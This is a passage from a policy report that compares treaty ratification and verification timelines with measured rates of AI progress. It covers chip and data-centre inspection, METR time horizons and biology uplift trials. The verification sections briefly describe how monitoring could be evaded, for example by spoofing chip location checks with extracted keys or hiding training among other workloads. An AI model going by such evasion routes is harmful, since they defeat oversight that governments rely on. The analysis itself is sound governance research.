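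Supporters of the CTBT have been reluctant to use provisional application. At a 2009 conference on bringing the treaty into force, no government raised the idea in its official statement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CTBT Article XIV Conference*. Carlson suggests that willing states could apply only the ban on testing, but this would add little unless the nuclear-armed states took part.

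Provisional application is also of limited use where a legislature has to approve a treaty. The International Law Commission stresses that it is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures", and some countries' laws forbid it. A state that has agreed to apply a treaty provisionally cannot later cite its own law to excuse a failure to comply, so cautious governments often agree only as far as their constitutions permit.

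Before the Senate voted on an AI treaty, an American president could probably have federal agencies share incident reports with China or restrict the government's own military systems. Sending foreign inspectors into a private company's data centre would be much harder, because the president would need legal authority over the company. If existing law did not provide it, the inspections would have to wait for Congress to pass a new law.

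## Building the means to check compliance

For three of the four main treaties, governments began preparing inspectors and equipment before the treaty became binding. The BWC still has no inspectors. The table gives the dates and adds the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles.

| System | Preparation began | Treaty in force | Checks began | Later milestone |
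|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards under the NPT | July 1957, when the IAEA opened | Mar 1970 | Feb 1972 (first agreement, Finland) | Stronger protocol, May 1997 |
| Chemical weapons inspection | Feb 1993 | Apr 1997 | June 1997 | End of declared stocks, July 2023 |
| Test-ban monitoring | Nov 1996 | Not in force | 2000 | 307 of 337 facilities certified by end of 2025 |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Jan 1988 | June 1988 | July 1988 | End of inspections, May 2001 |

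### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA had existed for almost thirteen years when the NPT took effect. In the early 1960s its inspectors checked only particular reactors and fuel shipments, usually because the supplier had insisted. The NPT required every party without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all its nuclear material, so the agency needed new rules. A committee of its board wrote a model agreement between June 1970 and March 1971, and the agency published it in 1972. Drafting was quick partly because the agency already had a decade of experience.

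Each state then had to conclude its own agreement based on the model. Finland's took effect in February 1972, but Japan's and the one covering West Germany and its neighbours took effect only in 1977. The 9.4-year average that Guest used for richer countries measures this stage.

Safeguards work much like an audit. A state declares how much nuclear material each site holds. Inspectors add what has arrived, subtract what has left and compare the result with what they measure on site. The state has to explain any shortfall. Seals and cameras help monitor the material between visits. According to NTI, the IAEA can also carry out special inspections when it considers a state's information inadequate.

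The method worked less well for material that a state had not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at a site the agency had visited regularly. In May 1997, six years after the discovery, the board approved a model protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret work. Each state still chooses whether to accept the protocol.

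States can also withdraw the extra access. Iran began applying the protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). By the end of June 2025, after military attacks on the country, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for their safety.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. In 2023 its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about eleven days per site, so the system depends heavily on records, seals and cameras.

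### Chemical weapons inspectors

A preparatory commission for the CWC began work in The Hague in February 1993, a month after the treaty opened for signature. Its staff drafted inspection manuals, chose equipment, and hired and trained the first inspectors. Hungary's ratification fixed the date of entry into force and left them six months to finish. Inspections began in June 1997, within weeks of the treaty taking effect. The four years of preparation delayed the treaty very little, because governments were ratifying it during the same period.

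National law caused a longer delay in the United States. Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law that the treaty required. The detailed rules for companies followed at the end of 1999, and inspectors first entered private American chemical plants in 2000. Private companies also own most of the large AI data centres, so an AI treaty could face the same delay.

Destroying the weapons took much longer than starting to inspect them. The treaty allowed ten years, but the United States destroyed the last of its stock only in July 2023, sixteen years after that deadline. By then, all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes declared by the treaty's parties had been destroyed. Governments had to build special plants to destroy the weapons safely, often against local opposition. A count of declared weapons can also miss undeclared ones. Iraq had exposed the same weakness in nuclear safeguards, and Syria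 used chemical weapons after joining the treaty.

### A monitoring network for a treaty not yet in force

The CTBT's signatories set up a preparatory commission two months after the treaty opened for signature, and its staff started work in Vienna in March 1997, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for shock waves, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases.

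The first stations officially began reporting in 2000, according to EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*. The CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* notes that the network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, the first in October 2006, when the network was still unfinished.

Construction has slowed since then. The network had 300 certified facilities by 2020, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. It had 307 at the end of 2025. At that pace the last 30 would take more than twenty years. Eight of the remaining stations had their equipment and lacked only certification, but work on 13 others had not started. Only 50 of the 89 host countries had signed an agreement or arrangement with the commission about their facilities.

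Running costs also begin long before the treaty binds anyone. The CTBTO has nearly 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year, according to its factsheet (CTBTO, 2026). In 2025 more than 130 stations needed maintenance or other technical support, and some of the equipment is reaching the end of its useful life.

The treaty must be in force before anyone can carry out an on-site inspection or set up the executive council that would have to approve each request. In the meantime, staff and outside experts rehearse inspections. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes a mock inspection planned for 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. It is the first exercise of its kind since 2014, and the organisers had to move and postpone it after Sri Lanka said it could not host.

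Governments can therefore build much of a verification system in countries willing to host it before a treaty is binding, but they need a treaty in force to enter an unwilling country.

### Inspectors without a new agency

Inspections can start quickly when two governments check each other, as they did under the missile treaty. The United States created an inspection agency in January 1988, a month after signing the treaty, and inspectors from both sides began work that July. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre, about thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both arrangements lasted thirteen years.

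In treaties between two states, the parties usually check compliance themselves. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In the two-party agreements, the parties did the checking in 58 of 61 cases. A treaty between the United States and China would probably not have to wait for an international AI agency, though each government would have to admit the other's officials.

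### What inspectors would check in AI

An AI treaty could limit chips, data centres or training runs, and in practice inspectors would monitor chips and data centres to learn about training runs. A large training run uses thousands of chips such as Nvidia's H100 for weeks or months. According to a UN advisory brief (2025), the focus is on hardware because developers cannot train advanced models without it, and because it takes up large physical sites, which makes it easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

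According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to establish both that declared computing was what its owner says it was and that nobody did large-scale computing without declaring it.

Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 6.9 million of those hours, 300,000 are left unexplained. At that rate, a forbidden training run that needs 6 million chip-hours would take the owner twenty months. But twenty such data centres working together could finish the run in one month, so inspecting only the largest sites may not be enough.

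Checking what the chips did is harder than counting them. In one method, the company saves snapshots of its model during training, along with the data and settings it used. Inspectors then pick a few short stretches of the training, rerun them and see whether each produces the next snapshot.

The company will not want to hand over its model for this, so inspectors would run the test in a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build and secure. Beforehand, the company would give them a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the data without revealing the data itself. If the company later brought different data to the test, the string would not match. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) bases its main proposals on these two methods.

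### How long each method would take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most detailed estimates. The lead times in the table cover both designing a method and putting it into use.

| Method | What it would help establish | Tools needed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips | That a data centre holds what its owner declared | Existing | Could start almost immediately |
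| Register of chips and owners | How many chips there are, and where | Existing | Under 1 year |
| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | Whether anyone is hiding a project | Existing | Under 1 year |
| Monitored gates and perimeters | That chips do not enter or leave unnoticed | Existing | Under 2 years |
| Sensors for power use and network traffic | What kind of work chips are doing | New devices beside the chips | 1–3 years |
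| Chips that prove their location | That chips have not moved | Perhaps existing chips, if secure enough | 2–4 years |
| Re-running parts of training | That a training run was as declared | A neutral data centre | 1–5 years |
| Neutral data centre | That tests do not leak secrets | Perhaps new chips | 1–6 years |
| Sealed monitoring processors | That chips follow a range of rules | New hardware fitted to chips | 2–5 years |

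Scher and Thiergart assume that governments around the world would feel as much urgency as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that finding thousands of people to do the work would be easy. They call these "very optimistic assumptions" and have low confidence in most of the figures. The lead times therefore start from a political emergency that may be years away or never come.

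The numbers also date from November 2024, when Scher and Thiergart thought the world probably had a few million high-performance AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million. The two counts may not cover exactly the same chips, but a method that needs a device for every chip or server now needs many more devices.

#### Methods that use existing tools

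Researchers largely agree that counting chips needs no new technology. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 methods by readiness and put physical inspection among those governments could use now. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also states that inspectors could start almost immediately, but it summarises Scher and Thiergart's study, so it is not independent support.

Inspectors may not have to travel for every check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections and remote tours directed by an auditor as relatively established methods. It suggests trying them on export controls, which already restrict where some chips may go, before they are needed for a treaty. This would give governments an early start like the CTBT's, with an immediate use to justify the cost.

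Remote checks of a chip's location rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a reply that arrives within two thousandths of a second must come from a chip no more than about 300 kilometres away. Ansari reports an estimate that the servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracts the key can have another device reply in the chip's place, and existing chips may not withstand an attempt by a government that possesses them.

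#### Methods that need new hardware

Engineers can add monitoring to the equipment around AI chips much sooner than they can redesign the chips. According to Harack and colleagues, such add-on devices might take as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow one to three years for sensors and two to five for sealed monitoring processors. The shorter figure is a best case, which explains part of the difference, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge open questions about the time and cost of installing network monitors on a large scale.

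Published work suggests that these devices were still at an early stage in 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) gave a schematic design for a device to record the traffic in and out of a group of chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reported measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including cases in which training was hidden among other work. Such laboratory measurements are a long way from a sensor that a hostile government cannot fool. This slow progress doesn't disprove the estimate of several months, which was for a focused effort that no government appears to have made.

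Building monitoring into the chips themselves would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips were in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China and the United States might each suspect that a monitoring circuit designed by the other had a hidden purpose.

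These studies' estimates are not independent. Scher also contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues, as did Onni Aarne, whose earlier work is the source of Ansari's figures. The field is also small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes an early workshop on verifying AI treaties that drew about forty people.

### Access as a substitute for technology

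Researchers disagree most about whether a treaty has to wait for the new hardware. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could verify such rules with methods they already have.

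Under the commentary's proposal, inspectors from each country would work inside the other's leading AI companies. They could enter buildings, question staff, and read internal messages, code, and records of chip use. Companies already keep detailed logs of their experiments, so inspectors would not have to wait for new monitoring devices.

The two positions are compatible because they make different assumptions about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that companies, armies and intelligence agencies will have secrets to protect, so they look for methods that reveal little beyond compliance. The AI Frontiers proposal would let inspectors see almost everything, on the grounds that AI companies already leak secrets through staff who change jobs, published research and espionage. These leaks weaken the objection that inspections would expose secrets, but they don't remove it, because stealing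 some of a rival's secrets is slower and less certain than being shown almost all of them. Coe and Vaynman's account of failed arms control suggests that governments would hesitate to accept this exposure even if they wanted the treaty.

The proposal could also need many inspectors. A permanent team of thirty, as at Votkinsk, at each of just twenty companies and data centres would spend about 219,000 inspector-days a year on site, almost sixteen times the field days the IAEA reported for 2023. AI Frontiers suggests that AI systems could search company records for the inspectors, which would save labour but require both governments to trust the software.

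A treaty could start with intrusive inspections and replace some of them as better devices became available. This would avoid waiting years for the hardware, but only if both governments accepted an initial period in which they had few ways to protect their secrets.

### Finding undeclared data centres

AI inspectors would face the same problem the IAEA faced in Iraq. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings. Public research had located facilities holding only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, but that project looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

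Tracing chips through sales works better. The same research linked 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, of chips have no known owner. If dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, they expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail.

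New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits. If governments began registering chips at the factory now, inspectors would have fewer unregistered chips to find when a treaty took effect.

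### Where the comparison with weapons inspection fails

The CTBT's network can detect an explosion in a country that refuses to cooperate. No equivalent exists for AI training, which produces heat and uses electricity but emits no signal that distinguishes it from other heavy computing. Ansari notes that inspectors cannot tell training from work such as climate simulation by power use alone. Software that combines several measurements has recognised training with 95 percent accuracy, but the data came from cooperative computing centres. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who are trying to disguise their work.

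Nuclear accounting works because diverted material has to leave one place and turn up in another. A chip can do forbidden work without moving, then return to permitted work an hour later. Inspectors can count chips to learn what a country could do, but they need access to records or monitoring devices to learn what it did. A chemical plant can also switch between ordinary products and weapons, but the switch can leave residues. A chip keeps no comparable trace unless someone has set it up to log its work.

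The comparison also understates what AI inspectors can do. Uranium deposits and chemical plants are spread across many countries, while the chip supply passes through a few companies. Inspectors can also have a data centre's power cut off in an emergency, which is far quicker than destroying a chemical stockpile.

Stopping a data centre does not, however, remove the models it has already trained. The OPCW could confirm that all declared chemical weapons had been destroyed because each shell and container existed in only one place. A model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and a copy works as well as the original, so no inspector could confirm that a government had deleted every copy. A treaty that banned possession of a particular model would be much harder to verify than one that limited new training, and inspectors would need to keep watching the data centres large enough to run the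 model.

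## Measuring how fast AI is moving

The speed objection is that AI changes in months, and how many months depends on the measure. Developers release models every few weeks. The length of the software tasks these models can complete doubles in under four months, and the computing power behind them doubles in about five. Their ability to help someone make a biological weapon follows no steady rate.

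### Model generations

The research group Epoch AI publishes release dates and scores for most leading models. The scores come from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. For each generation, the table uses the strongest early model that Epoch AI scored. A dash marks a step from one generation to the next where at least one of the two models has no score.

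| Developer | Step | Months | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 (June 2020) to GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 33 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 29 | 24 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-6 (by Oct 2026) | Under 15 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 (Mar 2023) to Claude 2 (July 2023) | 4 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3 (early 2024) | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 to Claude 4 (May 2025) | 15 | 17 |
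| Anthropic | Claude 4 to Claude 5 (June 2026) | 13 | 19 |
| Google | Gemini 1 (Dec 2023) to Gemini 2 (Dec 2024) | 12 | 18 |
| Google | Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 (Nov 2025) | 11 | 18 |
| Google | Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 (by Oct 2026) | Under 12 | – |

The gaps between generations run from four months to almost three years, though most recent ones are close to a year. Progress per generation varies just as much. OpenAI gained almost 12 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, in under nine months, without changing the main version number. That is more than Anthropic gained from Claude 2 to Claude 3. Names can also be misleading, since GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier outside its numbered series.

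Counting every model, rather than only new generations, makes the gaps between releases far shorter. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google's pace was therefore about one model every two weeks or one generation in about eleven months, depending on which is counted.

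A somewhat better measure counts only models that take the top score. Thirteen reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every 53 days. But some beat the previous leader by less than a point, well inside the margin of error. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release, and no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

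### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs. The model usually works several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI model six times on each task. It then fits a curve for the chance p that the model completes a task that takes a person time t:

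p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which p = 1/2. The number β describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long they take people who are new to the job, and an employee who knows the project would be quicker.

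*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, which is less than the working week described in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

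The two end points alone would imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The difference from METR's trend isn't alarming, because the end points come from different sets of tasks and the trend also uses the models in between. Both rates are much faster than METR's earlier finding for the years since 2019, which *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) gives as a doubling every seven months.

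#### Why the measurement is getting harder

Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capability is becoming harder to measure. METR had already run short of difficult tasks, and in May 2026 it marked all results above 16 hours on its older set as unreliable. Timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, so most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

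METR also added tasks that call for judgment, where no computer can check the answer. In one, models designed tests of AI that METR might use in its research. Staff judged none of the tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that in a year the best model has moved from clearly below METR's standard to borderline. These tasks are too few to calculate a doubling time.

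#### The pace is firmer than the level

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times and for people who failed the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. One plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

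AI progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is reliable. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

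The larger doubt is whether METR's chart applies to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from the chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict.

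If so, the doubling time is 3.6 months for well-specified tasks with checkable answers and longer for messier work. Four months of data from one company are too little to say how much longer. But a treaty meant to deal with AI systems that run whole research projects should not rely on METR's rate as its only measure of how fast AI is moving.

### Indices and computing power

Composite indices cover more subjects than METR's tasks do. The table compares the growth of Epoch AI's index with that of METR's time horizon and several measures of computing power from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026.

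| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | 14 points | None, since it rises in a straight line |

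One measure of AI ability grows exponentially and another in a straight line over the same period because they use different scales. Epoch AI fixes its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and nobody knows whether a step from 130 to 140 is as big an improvement as one from 150 to 160. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. If Lewis is right, the data can't show whether AI is "improving exponentially", because the answer depends on the scale.

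Changes of speed on a single scale are more informative. Epoch AI found that the top score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. There are signs of a further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence at the company. According to a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase.

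Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check, with a margin of error of about three points on each score. By that measure, Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from early 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026, which fits METR's range.

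The index also gives an estimate of how long others take to catch up with a leader. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the first Chinese model to reach that score, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, came out eight months later.

Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It doesn't directly measure ability, because a better method can produce a stronger model from the same compute. But compute has real units. If governments set a limit at ten times the largest training run so far, training runs would reach it in about 17 months on the current trend. Inspectors could also hope to verify such a limit, since they would be counting chips and data centres anyway.

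Compute may not keep growing at this rate. The largest training runs are growing faster than the supply of new chips. This can continue only if they take a larger share of the chips or run for longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers will reach that length around 2027. They could then use more chips at once. Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, so the largest sites of 2028 are mostly under construction or planned already.

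### Ability to help make biological weapons

None of these general measures was designed to show how much AI helps someone make a weapon. Developers try to judge that with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability they consider dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In May 2025 the company applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies acted as a precaution and had not found that their models could take a beginner all the way to a weapon. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) also treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026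 the company judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that capability tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

Thresholds are a coarse measure of progress. Anthropic's best models gained 19 points on Epoch AI's index between May 2025 and June 2026 without reaching the next threshold. Each company also defines its own thresholds and judges whether its models have met them.

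#### The trial with 153 beginners

The most direct public evidence comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the ordinary internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off. Over eight weeks, participants working alone attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

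The main test was whether people could complete all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent of those without it, and they got further through almost every intermediate step. They struggled with assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

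Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have more than doubled a beginner's chances.

The trial also tested mid-2025 models. It began in June 2025, and by the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, five newer models had each taken the top score on Epoch AI's index. There seems to be no comparable public trial of the models of late 2026. The result therefore doesn't show that AI is no help now, and 15 more points on the index don't necessarily mean a matching gain in laboratory skill.

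#### Viruses designed by AI

In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for new viruses. According to Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, they trained two models on the genomes of more than two million viruses that infect bacteria. The models produced nearly 300 designs based on one well-studied virus, and 16 worked. Some killed bacteria that had become resistant to the original virus.

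These viruses cannot infect people, and the scientists deliberately kept viruses that can infect people out of the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, warned that someone could partly undo this safeguard by training the models further on dangerous viruses. It is unclear how easy that would be. The designers were experts with a good laboratory, so the experiment provides little evidence about what beginners could do. It concerns a different danger, that skilled people could make something new, and it used specialised models that general indices do not rank.

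#### Why the danger rises unevenly

Making a weapon takes several steps, and failing at any one of them means failing altogether. Suppose a beginner succeeds at three steps 80, 80 and 5 percent of the time. The chance of completing all three is about 3 percent. A new AI model that made the first two steps certain would score far better on tests of biological knowledge, but it would raise the overall chance only to 5 percent. If a later model then raised the third step from 5 to 50 percent, the overall chance would rise to 50 percent, even though test scores might have risen by the same amount both times.

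Training methods probably widen the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This is easiest when a computer can check each attempt immediately. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are possible. A cell culture experiment takes days to produce a result, so a model cannot practise on millions of them.

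The danger also depends on who can use a model. If its developer publishes the weights, everyone gets access to its abilities on the same day, even though no index of AI progress has changed.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Some treaty supporters care less about any one weapon than about AI that can do everything people can. Recent forecasts of when such AI will arrive range from 2027 to 2050, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

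Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives one of the earliest dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and uses the least demanding definition. Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI", which could do the mental tasks that people can typically do, before 2028 at more than half, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years but means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as The Free Press Journal reports in *'It's Soon'* (2026). One test Hassabis has proposed is whether a system that knows only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity, which very few people could have done.

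In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast in November, is more doubtful. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

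*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest dates. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) in 2047. A single occupation in which AI lags would delay the milestone, so the panel could agree with Legg about 2027 and still give these dates.

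Definitions do not explain the whole spread, since Patel's and Erdil's forecasts for roughly similar things differ by about a decade. Legg and Hassabis can see unreleased models, but they also lead a company that benefits when people expect AGI soon. The panel has no such interest, but it answered before GPT-6 and Gemini 4 came out.

### Which unit to use

The choice of unit should follow from what a treaty is meant to control.

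| Question | Best available unit |
|---|---|
| How soon will a treaty that names particular models be out of date? | Release dates |
| How much longer will the software tasks be that AI can complete by a given year? | METR's doubling time |
| When will developers pass a limit on the size of training runs? | Growth of training compute |
| How long will a leader's advantage last? | Time until a rival reaches the same index score |
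| When will AI make a particular weapon much easier to build? | Capability thresholds and laboratory trials |
| How long is there to prepare for human-level AI? | Forecasts that share the treaty's definition |

For general comparisons, METR's doubling time is the best single figure, because it has held up under reanalysis and people can understand what is doubling. A range from 3.6 months to the older figure of seven is safer, since progress on open-ended work appears to be slower. Over two years, doubling every seven months gives an elevenfold increase, while doubling every 3.6 months gives a hundredfold one. Growth could be even faster if AI is already speeding up its own development, and all such projections assume that governments do nothing to slow AI progress.

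There is no rate of AI progress to extrapolate for biological weapons, so a government that wants to know how much time it has would do better to pay for a new laboratory trial with each major generation of models and publish which models it used.

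## Setting treaty time beside AI time

Diplomats measure treaties in years, while METR measures AI progress in doubling times. Dividing one by the other puts them on the same scale:

doublings = months elapsed / doubling time in months

At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues give, the time horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year, which makes it ten times longer. At METR's older figure of seven months, it doubles 1.7 times a year and slightly more than triples.

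### What a ratification costs in doublings

The table applies the formula to the wait between signature and entry into force for three treaties. The last column uses a much slower rate from *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff. They measured the length of the tasks that models can complete without first writing out their reasoning, and found that it doubles about once a year. This ability matters for safety because developers cannot read plans that a model does not write down.

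| Treaty | Signature to force | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months | Growth at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 66 days | 0.6 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| BWC | 35.5 months | 9.9 | 930 times | 34 times | 8 times |
| CWC | 51.5 months | 14.3 | 20,000 times | 160 times | 20 times |

These figures convert past treaty delays into the unit people now use for AI progress, but they don't forecast what AI will do during the next delay of that length. If the CWC row were a forecast, today's best time horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 540,000 hours, or 270 years of one person's work. Nobody has tested a model on anything close to that long.

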